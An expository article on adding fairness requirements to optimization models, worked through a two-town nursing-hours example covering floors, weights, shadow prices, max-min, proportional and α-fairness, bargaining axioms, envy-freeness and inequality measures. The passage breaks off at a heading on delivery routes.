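# Fairness Constraints in Optimization: How They Change Solutions and Who Bears the Cost

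## Optimization models and how fairness enters them

Mathematical optimization is the branch of applied mathematics concerned with choosing the best decision from a set of possible ones. *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2012) discusses cases where managers and public agencies use it or could use it, including scheduling operating rooms, staffing call centers, reassigning landing slots in bad weather and matching donor organs with patients. The usual aim is to make some total, such as years of life gained, as large as possible, or some total cost as small as possible. The total doesn't show who gets what, so the decision with the best total may leave some people with very little. A planner who minds this can add a fairness requirement to the model. The requirement often changes the decision, and the new decision usually has a worse total. How much worse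 it is, and who ends up with less, depends on the limits of the problem and the exact form of the requirement.

### Two towns and 100 nursing hours

Suppose a health authority has 100 nursing hours a week to divide between town A and town B. An hour in A yields 3 units of benefit and an hour in B yields 1, perhaps because A's patients live close together and a nurse in B spends most of the day driving. A can use at most 60 hours because its clinic has a limited number of rooms.

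The authority has to settle two numbers: the hours *a* that go to A and the hours *b* that go to B. These are the decision variables. The constraints are the limits on them:

*a* + *b* ≤ 100, *a* ≤ 60, *a* ≥ 0, *b* ≥ 0.

The feasible set contains every decision that respects these limits. It includes giving each town 50 hours but not giving A 70 and B 30. The objective is the quantity the authority wants to maximize, here the total utility 3*a* + *b*. Utility is a numerical measure of how well a party fares.

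An hour does more good in A, so the total is largest when A gets the 60 hours its clinic can use and B gets the remaining 40. That gives A a utility of 180 and B a utility of 40, for a total of 220. The literature calls this total-maximizing solution utilitarian. Without the clinic's 60-hour limit, A would get all 100 hours, the total would be 300, and B would have nothing. As Bertsimas and colleagues point out, a sum of utilities is neutral toward inequality, so 110 for each town would give the same total as 180 and 40, if the authority could achieve it.

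Fairness depends less on the hours than on what the towns get out of them, so it helps to replace every feasible decision with the pair of utilities it produces. The set of all such pairs is the utility set, an idea that Bertsimas and colleagues trace to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1947. For the two towns it is a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (180, 0), (180, 40) and (0, 100), with A's utility first. Working with utilities simplifies bigger problems a great deal. A call-center manager's decisions about staffing levels and call routing can be very complicated, but each point in the utility set has only one number per class of customer, which is the value of the service to that class minus a penalty for the time it spends waiting.

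Some points in the utility set are wasteful. If A gets 50 hours and B gets 30, the utilities are 150 and 30, and 20 hours go unused. Giving those hours to B would yield (150, 50), which is better for B and worse for nobody, so the point (150, 30) is Pareto-dominated. A solution that no other feasible solution dominates is Pareto-optimal, and the Pareto-optimal points form the Pareto frontier. For the two towns, the frontier is the sloping edge from (180, 40) to (0, 100), where every hour is in use. Moving one hour from A to B along this edge lowers A's utility by 3 and raises B's by 1. A's utility on the edge is therefore 300 minus three times B's, and the total is 300 minus twice B's.

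### A floor for town B

Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, describe two general ways to bring fairness into a model like this one. The planner can keep the original objective and require that a fairness measure, calculated from the utilities, reach at least a given level, or can put the measure into the objective itself. The measure might be the lowest utility, the product of the utilities or something else, and choosing it is a large question of its own. Both approaches are common in practice. Karsu and Morton (2015), in *Inequity averse optimisation in operational research*, a survey of ten years of published models, cite a model for dispatching ambulance crews that uses constraints to set a minimum level for each party.

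The simplest constraint of this kind is a floor, which requires B's utility to be at least some set number. The authority still maximizes total utility, but only over decisions that meet the floor.

| Floor for B | Hours for A | Hours for B | A's utility | B's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or less | 60 | 40 | 180 | 40 | 220 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| 70 | 30 | 70 | 90 | 70 | 160 |
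| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

A floor of 30 changes nothing, because B already has 40 without it. The floor becomes binding, meaning that it changes the solution, once it exceeds 40. Each extra unit guaranteed to B then lowers the total by 2, because A loses 3 units and B gains 1. This rate is the floor's shadow price, the amount by which the objective falls when the planner tightens the constraint by one unit. If the floor is above 100, the problem has no solution, because B could not reach it even with every nurse in the region.

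A shadow price holds only over a range. MOSEK's *Sensitivity Analysis*, the documentation of an optimization program, shows that in a linear model (one where every quantity changes in fixed proportion to the decisions) the best attainable value is a piecewise linear function of a constraint's bound. Its graph consists of straight stretches that meet at kinks. The example of the two towns has one kink, at a floor of 40, where the price goes from 0 to 2. A second appears if B's first 70 hours yield 1 unit each and any further hours only half a unit, because the most urgent visits come first. The price stays at 2 for floors between 40 and 70. Beyond 70, one more unit for B takes two hours from A, which loses 6 units, so the price rises to 5. In a model of this type, each further unit guaranteed reduces the total by at least as much as the one before, so raising a modest floor by half can greatly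 increase the loss.

The floor also shifts the loss from a budget cut from B to A and makes it larger. Suppose the authority has only 99 nursing hours. Without a floor, A keeps its 60 hours and B loses one, so the total falls by 1. With a floor of 50, B's share is protected, so A loses the hour and the total falls by 3. The shadow price of a nursing hour is therefore 1 without the floor and 3 with it.

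A floor never raises the total, because every decision that meets the floor was already available without it. For the same reason, no added constraint, fair or unfair, can raise the optimum of the objective. This holds only for the objective as the model defines it. If the authority has badly overestimated A's yield, and an hour there really produces half a unit, then the floor of 50 raises the true total from 70 to 75.

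Nor does the argument settle who loses. The floor of 50 lowers the total from 220 to 200. Compare a rule that caps B at 20 hours. A still cannot use more than 60, so 20 hours go idle, A stays at 180, B drops to 20, and the total is again 200. Judged by the objective the two constraints are equally costly. Under the floor A loses 30 and B gains 10, whereas under the cap B loses 20 and nobody gains anything. (The cap also leads to a Pareto-dominated result, which a floor on B's utility cannot do: any solution that was better for one town and worse for neither would meet the floor too, and would have a higher total, so the authority would have chosen it instead.)

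A small increase in total distance can also hide a large increase for one person. Karsu and Morton describe three customers and two possible sites for an emergency facility. The customers are 0, 5 and 5 units from the first site and 3, 4 and 4 units from the second. The first site has the shorter total distance, but a rule that nobody may travel more than 4 units forces the choice of the second. Total distance rises only from 10 to 11, but one customer travels 3 units further while the other two save 1 each. Karsu and Morton hold that there is no objective way to say which site is better, and that reasonable people may differ.

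### A weight on town B

Instead of a guarantee, the authority can give B's utility extra weight in the objective. It then maximizes 3*a* + *w* × *b*, where *w* is the number of units in A that it considers equal in value to one unit in B. When *w* is 1, the objective is the unweighted total.

With a weight of 2, an hour is still worth more in A (3 against 2), so the solution stays at 180 and 40, as it does at 2.9. At 3.1, an hour is worth more in B. Since B can use any number of hours, it gets all of them, leaving A with 0 and B with 100. At exactly 3, every point on the sloping edge scores 300, so all of them are optimal. The authority can get 120 for A and 60 for B by setting a floor of 60 for B, but no weight makes that the only optimal solution.

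The jump happens because the frontier is straight. When both the objective and the constraints are linear, some corner of the utility set is always among the best points, so changing the weight has no effect until the optimum moves to another corner. In the version where B's hours lose half their value after the first 70, the frontier has an additional corner at 90 for A and 70 for B, which is optimal for weights between 3 and 6. If the frontier curved smoothly outward, each point on it would be optimal for some weight, and the planner could move along it gradually.

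Where the frontier bends inward, there are also undominated plans that no choice of weights will select. This can easily happen with yes-or-no decisions, as in Chen and Hooker's triage example, where a clinic on a fixed budget either treats a patient or doesn't. Suppose the authority has only three staffing plans, which give towns A and B utilities of (180, 40), (90, 60) and (0, 100). None dominates another. The middle plan beats the first only if the weight on B, relative to A, is at least 4.5, and it beats the last only if that weight is at most 2.25. No weight satisfies both conditions, but a floor of 50 selects the middle plan. *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) examines the use of weights to trace out a Pareto frontier. The authority could also draw lots. An even chance of the first or last plan gives the towns expected utilities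 of 90 and 70, which is better than the middle plan on average, though one town does badly in any given week.

Floors involve the same trade-off that weights make explicit. Anyone who insists on a floor of 50 has implicitly accepted that the last unit for B was worth giving up 3 units for A. The two numbers in the example express this same trade-off. A unit for B already counts once in the total, and the shadow price of 2 is the extra weight on top of that, which gives 3, the weight at which the solution jumps. A planner can therefore set the floor, use its shadow price to find the implied weight, and ask whether the authority would be willing to defend that weight in public.

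A weighted objective always has a solution if the original problem had one, whereas a floor may be impossible to meet. If all the weights are positive, the result is also always Pareto-optimal, a property that *Existence and Computation of Fair Allocations under Constraints* (2026) uses to prove that certain fair divisions exist. But the weights are hard to choose. Chen and Hooker review several published proposals for combining total utility with a measure of equality, and for each they ask what justifies the choice of weight. The choice is hardest when the two quantities have different units. If a modeler combines life-years with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, the weight has no everyday meaning. The weight on B at least has one, since it is a rate of exchange between the towns, but people in A and B will not agree on it. A floor is easier to explain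 to the people it protects, which is probably a good part of its appeal and also a reason to look at the shadow price before promising one.

### Whether the units are the same

Adding 180 and 40 makes sense only if a unit in A and a unit in B are equal amounts of the same thing. Suppose the authority starts recording B's benefit in units a quarter of the size. An hour in B now yields 4 units, so the total-maximizing solution gives B all 100 hours, even though the actual benefit of an hour has not changed in either town. Comparing minimums has the same problem. At the original solution, B's benefit is now recorded as 160 instead of 40, so B looks nearly as well off as A rather than far worse off.

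Some applications measure every party's utility in the same units. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) gives the examples of quality-adjusted life-years (years of life, counted for less when health is poor) in organ transplantation, minutes of delay in air traffic, and money in business. In other applications, utility only expresses each party's own ranking of the options, and an analyst can stretch or shift one party's scale without changing that ranking. To compare parties, a planner must then put their utilities on a common scale. Bertsimas and colleagues note that analysts commonly do this by normalizing, for example by setting the most each party could achieve to 1.

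Normalizing divides each town's benefit by the most it could get, which is 180 for A and 100 for B. An hour is then worth 1/60 in A and 1/100 in B, so the solution jumps at a weight of 5/3 instead of 3. Normalizing also builds in the judgment that a town that can gain little from nursing is fully served once it has that little. Chen and Hooker object that some well-known derivations of fair solutions assume that the parties' scales are not comparable, which arguably rules out the comparisons needed to judge what is fair. The two-town example avoids this problem by assuming that both towns' benefits are measured in the same unit, such as days of good health, so 3 in A is three times 1 in B.

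## The main criteria of fair division

The nursing authority can use a floor or a weight to reach different points on the Pareto frontier, but someone has to choose its value first. The criteria of fair division replace that choice with a principle. Pareto optimality alone can't determine which point to choose, because every point on the frontier satisfies it. Moulin, in *Cardinal Welfarism*, calls efficiency "orthogonal" to questions of distribution.

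In the calculations below, *x* is A's utility and *y* is B's, so the frontier is the line *x* = 300 − 3*y*, with *x* at most 180.

### Max-min fairness

Max-min fairness makes the lowest utility as high as possible. If several solutions do this equally well, it takes those with the highest second-lowest utility, then the highest third-lowest, and so on. (Many authors use "maximin" for the first step alone and "leximin" or "leximax" for the whole procedure.) For parties with utilities *u*₁, …, *u*ₙ, the first step is:

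maximize min(*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ)

As long as A is better off than B, moving an hour from A to B raises the lower of the two utilities. This stops being true when the utilities are equal, which means 300 − 3*y* = *y*, so *y* = 75. A gets 25 hours and B gets 75, so each town has a utility of 75 and the total is 150.

The philosopher John Rawls gave the criterion its best-known defense. His difference principle allows inequality only so far as it improves the position of the worst-off. Rawls imagines people agreeing on the rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they will turn out to be. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (Chen and Hooker, 2020) summarizes his argument that no rational person would accept a place at the bottom unless they would have been even worse off under any other policy. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar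 thought experiment to defend maximizing the total. Someone with an equal chance of living in either town can expect 110 units from the total-maximizing solution and only 75 from the equal one. Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about whether a person choosing under such uncertainty should go by the average or the worst case. Rawls also meant his principle for the basic institutions of society, and for goods that any rational person would want, so applying it to nursing rosters goes further than he did.

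The later steps matter when one party reaches a limit. If B could use only 50 hours, its utility could not exceed 50, and A would need fewer than 17 hours to match it. A planner who looked only at the lowest utility would have no reason to hand out the other 33 hours. The second step would give them to A, raising its utility to 150.

No later step helps when improving the worst-off party's position takes a very large amount of resources. Chen and Hooker give a formula for the simple case in which hours are the only limit and an hour yields *k*ᵢ units for party *i*. The equal level is the number of hours divided by the sum of the 1/*k*ᵢ. For the two towns that is 100 / (1/3 + 1) = 75. Now add a remote village, C, where it takes 100 hours to produce a single unit. The equal level becomes 100 / (1/3 + 1 + 100), which is just under 1. The village uses almost 99 of the 100 weekly hours, and A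 and B fall from 75 to the same level as C. Chen and Hooker's example is a patient with an incurable disease. Limiting C to 50 hours raises A and B to 37.5 each, but the criterion itself does not supply that limit.

### Proportional fairness

Proportional fairness maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the utilities, or, what comes to the same thing, their product:

maximize log *u*₁ + … + log *u*ₙ

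For the two towns the product is (300 − 3*y*) × *y*, which is largest at *y* = 50. Each town then has 50 hours, A gets 150 and B gets 50, for a total of 200.

Because of the logarithm, percentage changes in utility matter rather than absolute changes. When A's utility is 180 and B's is 40, moving an hour to B lowers A's utility by 1.7 percent and raises B's by 2.5 percent, so the sum of the logarithms rises. At 150 and 50, both changes are 2 percent, and moving more time would not raise the sum. Engineers often use the criterion to share bandwidth in telecommunication networks and to time traffic lights.

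The mathematician John Nash arrived at the same formula in 1950 by asking what two rational people would agree on if they had to bargain. In his answer, the Nash bargaining solution (a different idea from the Nash equilibrium), the parties maximize the product of their gains over the default, which is what each would have if the talks failed. Later theorists showed that certain step-by-step bargaining procedures lead to the same outcome.

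Chen and Hooker doubt that this makes the outcome fair, because rational bargaining from an unfair starting point can end in an unfair result. For example, suppose that without an agreement town A would keep enough nurses for 60 units and town B would have none. The product is now (240 − 3*y*) × *y*, which is largest at *y* = 40. The solution gives A 180 units and B 40, which is what the authority would have chosen with no concern for fairness.

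### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed comparing what each party gets with the most it could have got. Their solution gives every party the same share β of its best possible utility, and makes that share as large as possible:

maximize β, subject to *u*ᵢ = β × *u*ᵢᵐᵃˣ for every party *i*

A's best is 180 and B's is 100, and each gets the same share β of their best. On the frontier, 180β = 300 − 3 × 100β, so β = 300/480 = 0.625. A gets 112.5, B gets 62.5, and the total is 175. If the default is above zero, β is the share of the possible gain over the default.

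The moral idea is equal sacrifice, so each town gives up 37.5 percent of the best outcome it could have had. Chen and Hooker suggest that this suits wage negotiations, where labor and management may see a settlement as fair if both make the same relative concession. It suits medicine less well, because it could direct treatment to people with a common cold so that they reach the same fraction of their health potential as patients with kidney failure. It is unclear why the good fortune of having a high potential should entitle someone to more. The solution also has no parameter that a planner could adjust to give the worse-off more.

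### α-fairness

α-fairness has such a parameter. For a number α of zero or more, it maximizes

(*u*₁^(1−α) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−α)) / (1 − α),

and for α = 1, where the formula would divide by zero, it uses the sum of logarithms. At α = 0 the formula is the plain total. As α grows without limit the solution approaches max-min fairness. The economist Anthony Atkinson used a function of this form in 1970 to measure income inequality, with the parameter standing for society's aversion to inequality. In health economics, according to Bleichrodt (1997), Wagstaff suggested in 1991 that planners use it to combine equity and efficiency.

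The parameter α sets a rate of exchange between the parties. If one party has *x* and a worse-off party has *y*, one more unit for the worse-off party is worth (*x*/*y*)^α units of the other's. When A has 180 and B has 40, the ratio is 4.5. With α = 1, a unit for B is therefore worth 4.5 units for A, and since A loses only 3 units for each unit B gains, the authority should move hours to B. With α = 0.5, a unit for B is worth only about 2.1 units for A, so the authority should leave the allocation as it is. The decision changes where 4.5^α = 3, at an α of about 0.73.

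Above it, hours move to B until (*x*/*y*)^α = 3. For α = 2, *x* is about 1.73 times *y*, and combining this with *x* = 300 − 3*y* gives about 110 for A and 63 for B.

| Criterion | Hours for A | Hours for B | A's utility | B's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total-maximizing (α below 0.73) | 60 | 40 | 180 | 40 | 220 |
| Proportional fairness (α = 1) | 50 | 50 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 37.5 | 62.5 | 112.5 | 62.5 | 175 |
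| α = 2 | 36.6 | 63.4 | 109.8 | 63.4 | 173.2 |
| Max-min fairness | 25 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 150 |

Bertsimas and colleagues call the large-α limit the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution rather than max-min fairness. The two coincide when the analyst first normalizes utilities, because parties with equal normalized utilities get equal shares of their best possible utilities (0.625 for each town).

Chen and Hooker object that α has no meaning outside the formula, so nobody can say which value suits a hospital or an airport. They also find it odd that, with α = 1, utilities of (50, 50) score the same as (1, 2500). The score can stay the same while the second party's utility rises without limit and the first party's shrinks toward zero. With α = 2, (50, 50) scores the same as a little over 25 for one party and an arbitrarily large amount for the other. Values of α below 1 avoid this but can leave someone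 with nothing. With α = 0.5, for example, (50, 50) scores the same as (0, 200).

Fleurbaey and Maniquet, in *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare*, find that even a minimal aversion to inequality implies absolute priority for the worst-off when people have different preferences over several goods and the criterion has to respect those preferences. A planner in that setting can't choose a slight aversion to inequality, although an adjustable α suggests that this is possible.

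### Threshold criteria

Most people who sympathize with max-min fairness would still stop somewhere short of the village that takes 99 hours out of 100. Williams and Cookson, in *Equity in health* (2000), a handbook chapter on theories of justice in health economics, suggested a rule for two people that has a stopping point built in. Hooker and Williams (2011), in *Combining Equity and Utilitarianism in a Mathematical Programming Model*, developed it for any number of people. (This is a different Williams.) For two people, the rule maximizes

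- *u*₁ + *u*₂ if the utilities differ by Δ or more,
- 2 × min(*u*₁, *u*₂) + Δ if they differ by less.

Δ is added only so that the two formulas agree where they meet. For the towns, the solution that maximizes total utility has a gap of 140 and scores 220 if Δ is at most 140. The equal solution scores 2 × 75 + Δ. The authority therefore equalizes completely if Δ is above 70, and otherwise leaves B at 40. Equalizing lowers total utility by 70 in this example, so Δ is the largest such loss the authority will accept.

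For *n* people the function becomes

(*n* − 1)Δ + the sum over everyone of max(*u*ᵢ − Δ, *u*ₘᵢₙ),

where *u*ₘᵢₙ is the lowest utility. Anyone within Δ of the lowest counts as if they had the lowest, and everyone else counts at their own level. Hooker and Williams see the advantage over an abstract weight in the fact that Δ has the same unit as utility, such as years of healthy life. They propose that the people concerned look at what several values of Δ would imply in typical cases, choose one value, and then apply it to every decision.

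For example, suppose 999 of 1,000 patients can expect 20 more years of good health and one can expect a single year. A new policy would give that one patient 1.1 years, about five weeks more, and cut everyone else to 10. In total, the patients would lose almost 9,990 years.

Max-min fairness selects the new policy because it raises the lowest utility. Proportional fairness selects the old one, because halving the utility of 999 patients far outweighs a 10 percent gain for one. α-fairness selects the new policy once α is above about 4.5. The threshold rule's choice depends on Δ. If Δ is 5 years, the 999 are more than 5 years better off than the worst-off patient under both policies, so the rule compares total utility and selects the old policy, which has 19,981 against 9,991. The rule selects the new policy only if Δ is above about 18.9 years.

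However, this protection does not cover people within Δ of the worst-off. They can lose their whole advantage for any gain at the bottom, however small the gain and however many people lose. For example, if Δ is still 5, the worst-off patient can expect 15 years and the other 999 can expect 19, then everyone is within 5 years of the lowest and only the lowest counts. A policy that raises the one patient to 15.1 and cuts the others to 15.1 now wins, although it takes 3.9 years from each of 999 people.

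The function also can't distinguish between solutions that differ only inside the band. With three people, a Δ of 3 and a lowest utility of 0, it gives the same score to (0, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 3). Chen and Hooker designed a criterion to fix this. It first maximizes the function of Hooker and Williams, which fixes the lowest utility. With that held constant, a second function gives extra weight to the second-lowest utility, a third function to the third-lowest, and so on until the next person is more than Δ above the bottom. After that, the criterion maximizes total utility. It ranks (0, 3, 3) above (0, 0, 0), but since the first step is unchanged, both policies for the 1,000 patients come out as before.

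Chen and Hooker compared the two rules on 33 groups of patients who compete for a fixed budget, using cost data that they describe as outdated. When only the total counts, the average patient gets 7.54 quality-adjusted years and no dialysis group receives treatment. Under the older rule, most dialysis groups get treatment only when Δ passes about 5.6 years, and the average never falls below 7.03. Under the stepwise rule, which counts everyone near the bottom and not just the very lowest, the first dialysis groups get treatment at a Δ of 0.3. At first, most of the money comes from heart bypass patients. At a Δ of 13 or more, pacemaker patients also lose their treatment because they are the best off without it, and the average drops to 5.94, a much larger loss than under the older rule.

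Williams and Cookson also suggested the reverse arrangement, which maximizes the total until the gap reaches Δ and then switches to favoring the worst-off. For the towns, this keeps A at most Δ ahead of B. A Δ of 100 gives 150 and 50, and a Δ of 50 gives 112.5 and 62.5. The solution changes smoothly between these values, without the sudden jump at 70.

### Five axioms that no rule satisfies

Another way to choose among criteria is to list the properties any reasonable rule should have and see which rules have them all. Nash, and later Kalai and Smorodinsky, did this for two parties bargaining over a convex utility set, meaning that any mixture of two possible outcomes is also possible. Between them they used five axioms.

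- Pareto optimality: the outcome lies on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: if the utility set and the defaults look the same from both sides, both parties get the same utility.
- Scale invariance: measuring one party's utility in different units, or from a different zero, does not change the actual decision.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the chosen one remains, it is still the choice.
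- Monotonicity: suppose one party's best possible utility stays the same, and at every level for that party the other can now get at least as much as before. Then the other party does not end up worse off.

Nash proved that only proportional fairness satisfies the first four. In the example of the towns, if we measure A's utility in units of 150 and B's in units of 50, the frontier *x* = 300 − 3*y* becomes *X* + *Y* = 2. Without the clinic's limit, the utility set would be a triangle symmetric in *X* and *Y*, so symmetry and Pareto optimality would require the point (1, 1). The limit removes only points where *X* is above 1.2, so by independence (1, 1) is still the choice. By scale invariance, the choice in the original units is 150 for A and 50 for B. The general proof works the same way, because a change of units can fit any convex utility set inside such a triangle, with the point of largest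 product at (1, 1).

Proportional fairness violates the fifth axiom. Suppose a charity offers a mobile clinic that makes a new plan possible, worth 140 to A and 80 to B, and the authority can use it for any part of the year. A can now get more at nearly every level of B's utility, and B's best is still 100. Yet the largest product is now 140 × 80, so proportional fairness reduces A's utility from 150 to 140. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of the field, mentions this possibility as a weakness of Nash's solution. Proportional fairness is the only rule that satisfies the first four axioms, so no rule satisfies all five.

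Kalai and Smorodinsky kept monotonicity and gave up independence. Under their solution, the mobile clinic takes the towns from 112.5 and 62.5 to about 141 and 79, so both gain. Suppose instead that A's clinic loses some rooms and can use only 50 hours. The old solution is still feasible, since it needed only 37.5 hours for A. But A's best possible result has fallen from 180 to 150, so the solution now gives A less, 100 units, and B about 67. A loses 12.5 units because it can no longer use hours that the old solution did not give it. The proportionally fair solution stays at 150 and 50.

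Which axiom to drop is open to argument. Chen and Hooker note that monotonicity isn't always desirable, because an enlarged set may let one party gain a great deal while the other loses little. In the mobile clinic example, B gains 30 while A loses 10. Another option is to drop scale invariance. Max-min fairness satisfies all the axioms except this one. It would give B 43 hours instead of 75 if B's benefit were recorded in the quarter-size units tried earlier. Where everyone's benefit comes in the same unit, a planner has no reason to ignore that unit, so the impossibility matters much less.

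With more than two parties, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can also violate Pareto optimality. For example, an island might have its own nurse, who can't travel and can produce 80 units there. A and B still have to share their 100 hours, so neither can have more than 62.5 percent of its best without pushing the other below that. Equal shares hold the island to 62.5 percent too, so it gets 50 units and its nurse is idle for more than a third of the week, without benefiting A or B. In the extreme case that Chen and Hooker describe, one party can gain only if the others gain nothing, and the equal share is zero for everyone.

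### Envy-freeness and efficiency

All of these criteria need numbers for how well each party fares, and most need to compare those numbers between parties. Envy-freeness needs neither. A division is envy-free if no party prefers another's bundle to its own. In the nurse example, only an equal split of 50 hours each is envy-free. If A gets 60 hours and B gets 40, the people of B would rather have A's share. Under max-min fairness, A gets 25 and B gets 75, so the people of A would rather have B's share. The equal split is also Pareto-optimal and, in this example, the proportionally fair solution.

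Economists have a standard way to get both properties when several divisible goods must be shared. Everyone starts with an equal share of each good and then trades at market prices. If people's preferences are reasonably regular, the result is Pareto-optimal. It is also envy-free, because everyone had the same budget and could have bought anyone else's bundle.

Indivisible goods can make envy unavoidable, as when two heirs inherit one house. The usual compromise, according to *On the Fairness of Additive Welfarist Rules* (2024), is envy-freeness up to one good, which allows one party to envy another only if removing some single item from the other's bundle would end the envy. Such a division always exists. When the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items, the division with the largest product of utilities has this property and is also Pareto-optimal, which is a further argument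 for proportional fairness.

Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler showed in 1974 that the conflict can be deeper when people have to produce what they share, because a person's bundle then includes leisure and people differ in how much they can produce. In a simple example, two bakers each have ten hours in the day. The fast baker makes 10 loaves an hour and values an hour's rest as much as 5 loaves. The slow baker makes 1 loaf an hour and values an hour's rest as much as 2 loaves.

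Efficiency requires the fast baker to work all day, because each hour of work makes 10 loaves and costs only 5 loaves' worth of rest. The slow baker should rest, because an hour of work makes 1 loaf and costs 2. So there are 100 loaves to divide between a baker who has worked for ten hours and one who hasn't worked at all. The fast baker will envy the slow one unless the difference in loaves makes up for ten hours of rest, which takes at least 50 loaves more. But the slow baker values those ten hours at only 20 loaves, and will envy the fast one if the difference is any larger than 20. No division satisfies both conditions. (Making the slow baker work for no bread at all is also Pareto-optimal, strange as it sounds, but it leaves the slow baker envious.)

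Efficiency and envy-freeness would not conflict if the fast baker were the one who cared less about rest. *Equity with Dedicated Factors* (Kranich, 2017) shows that, under standard assumptions, efficient envy-free allocations also exist when the inputs are useful only in production, so that nobody wants to keep them for themselves. Kranich still thinks envy-freeness is the wrong test in that case, and proposes criteria that also consider how much influence each person has on what the inputs are used for.

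Another response is to give up envy-freeness and require egalitarian equivalence, which means that each baker finds their share exactly as good as one common reference bundle. If the reference is a full day's rest plus some bread, the fast baker gets 75 loaves and the slow baker 25, and both are as well off as with ten hours of rest and 25 loaves. If the reference is bread with no rest, they get 60 and 40. Both divisions are Pareto-optimal, but switching from the first reference to the second moves 15 loaves from the fast baker to the slow one.

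## Equality requirements that make everyone worse off

In the island example, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution left a nurse idle for more than a third of the week, although nobody else could use the time. Requiring parties to end up equal, or nearly equal, can cause the same waste with only two parties. It can also cause waste that is harder to see, because every resource is in use.

### A cap on the gap between two towns

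Suppose again that town B can use at most 50 nursing hours, so max-min fairness gives A a utility of 150 and B a utility of 50. If the authority requires equal utilities instead, A's must fall to 50. A third of the week's nursing time goes unused, total utility falls from 200 to 100, and B still has 50. Philosophers call this leveling down, which means reducing inequality by making the better-off worse off while nobody gains.

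Without B's limit, the same requirement gives each town 75, which is Pareto-optimal and the max-min solution. So an equality rule can work well for years and become wasteful once a party reaches a limit.

A looser rule has the same problem. Suppose the authority maximizes the total but caps the gap between the towns.

| Largest gap allowed | Hours for A | Hours for B | Unused hours | A's utility | B's utility | Total |
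|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 or more | 60 | 40 | 0 | 180 | 40 | 220 |
| 120 | 55 | 45 | 0 | 165 | 45 | 210 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| 60 | 36.7 | 50 | 13.3 | 110 | 50 | 160 |
| 0 | 16.7 | 50 | 33.3 | 50 | 50 | 100 |

As the gap narrows from 140 to 100, A loses 3 and B gains 1 for every 4 units of narrowing. Below 100, A loses 4 and B gains nothing. The cap's shadow price doubles at that point, from 0.5 to 1, but a planner who sees only the price can't tell that B has stopped gaining.

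If the authority aimed only to narrow the gap, it could send every nurse home, since 0 and 0 are equal. *Workload Equity in Vehicle Routing Problems* (Matl, Hartl and Vidal, 2016) describes this as a known problem in choosing sites for public facilities. A model that directly minimizes inequality in people's distance from a facility may put it as far away as possible, so that everyone has an almost equal lack of service.

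### Inequality measures and monotonicity

When there are more than two parties, an inequality measure combines the gaps between them into one number. Matl and colleagues compare six measures that planners use for drivers' workloads. Less work is better, so a low score is good. The table shows each measure's score for two groups of four drivers.

| Measure | Calculation | 10, 9, 8 and 7 hours | 5, 4, 2 and 1 hours |
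|---|---|---|---|
| Longest workload | the largest number | 10 | 5 |
| Lexicographic version | the largest, then the second largest, and so on | worse | better |
| Range | largest minus smallest | 3 | 4 |
| Mean absolute deviation | average distance from the mean | 1 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation | square root of the average squared distance from the mean | 1.12 | 1.58 |
| Gini coefficient | average difference between pairs, divided by twice the mean | 0.07 | 0.29 |

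Every driver in the second group has less work than their counterpart in the first, yet the first group scores better on the last four measures, which depend only on how far apart the workloads are. The first two measures apply max-min fairness to burdens instead of benefits.

Matl and colleagues judge the measures by eight properties, most of them from the economics of income inequality.

- Inequality relevance: the score is zero if all workloads are equal and positive otherwise.
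- Transitivity: if one distribution scores at least as high as a second, and the second at least as high as a third, the first scores at least as high as the third.
- Scale invariance: multiplying every workload by the same number leaves the score unchanged.
- Translation invariance: adding the same amount to every workload leaves the score unchanged.
- Population independence: duplicating the whole group leaves the score unchanged.
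- Anonymity: it makes no difference which driver has which workload.
- Monotonicity: if some workloads rise and none falls, the score does not improve.
- The Pigou–Dalton transfer principle: shifting work from a busier driver to a less busy one, by less than the difference between them, does not make the score worse.

None of the six measures has all eight properties. Some of the properties express a value judgment. For example, under scale invariance, two drivers who work 4 and 6 hours are as unequal as two who work 8 and 12, whereas under translation invariance they are as unequal as two who work 8 and 10.

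No measure can satisfy both inequality relevance and monotonicity. If two drivers work 5 and 4 hours, inequality relevance requires a score above zero. Giving the second driver an hour of pointless work makes the workloads equal, so the score must fall to zero, even though the change hurts one driver and helps nobody. This violates monotonicity. Any measure that reaches its best value only at equality will improve under some changes that make people worse off.

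The two monotonic measures have the drawback of ignoring much of how work is distributed. If only the longest workload counts, workloads of 20, 15, 10 and 5 hours tie with 20, 10, 10 and 10, while 19, 19, 11 and 1 rank above 20, 10, 10 and 10. The lexicographic version breaks the tie but ranks the second pair the same way.

Monotonicity matters less when the total is fixed. If drivers split 200 parcels, nobody can get more unless somebody gets fewer, so the planner can't level down. The range or the standard deviation is then a reasonable measure of inequality. Driving distance and the benefit from nursing hours have no fixed total, so monotonicity matters more for them.

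These measures can also fail the worst-off without leveling down. Bertsimas and colleagues compare utilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0.8) with (0.45, 0.55, 0.72). The second solution is more equal by range, standard deviation, Gini coefficient and several other standard measures. Yet the lowest utility falls from 0.5 to 0.45, and the total falls from 1.8 to 1.72. Neither solution dominates the other, since the middle party gains 0.05 in the second. For this reason Bertsimas and colleagues measure fairness by the lowest utility, the only one of the common measures they considered that is easy to interpret and always rates the max-min solution as the fairest among the Pareto-optimal ones.

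### Delivery routes

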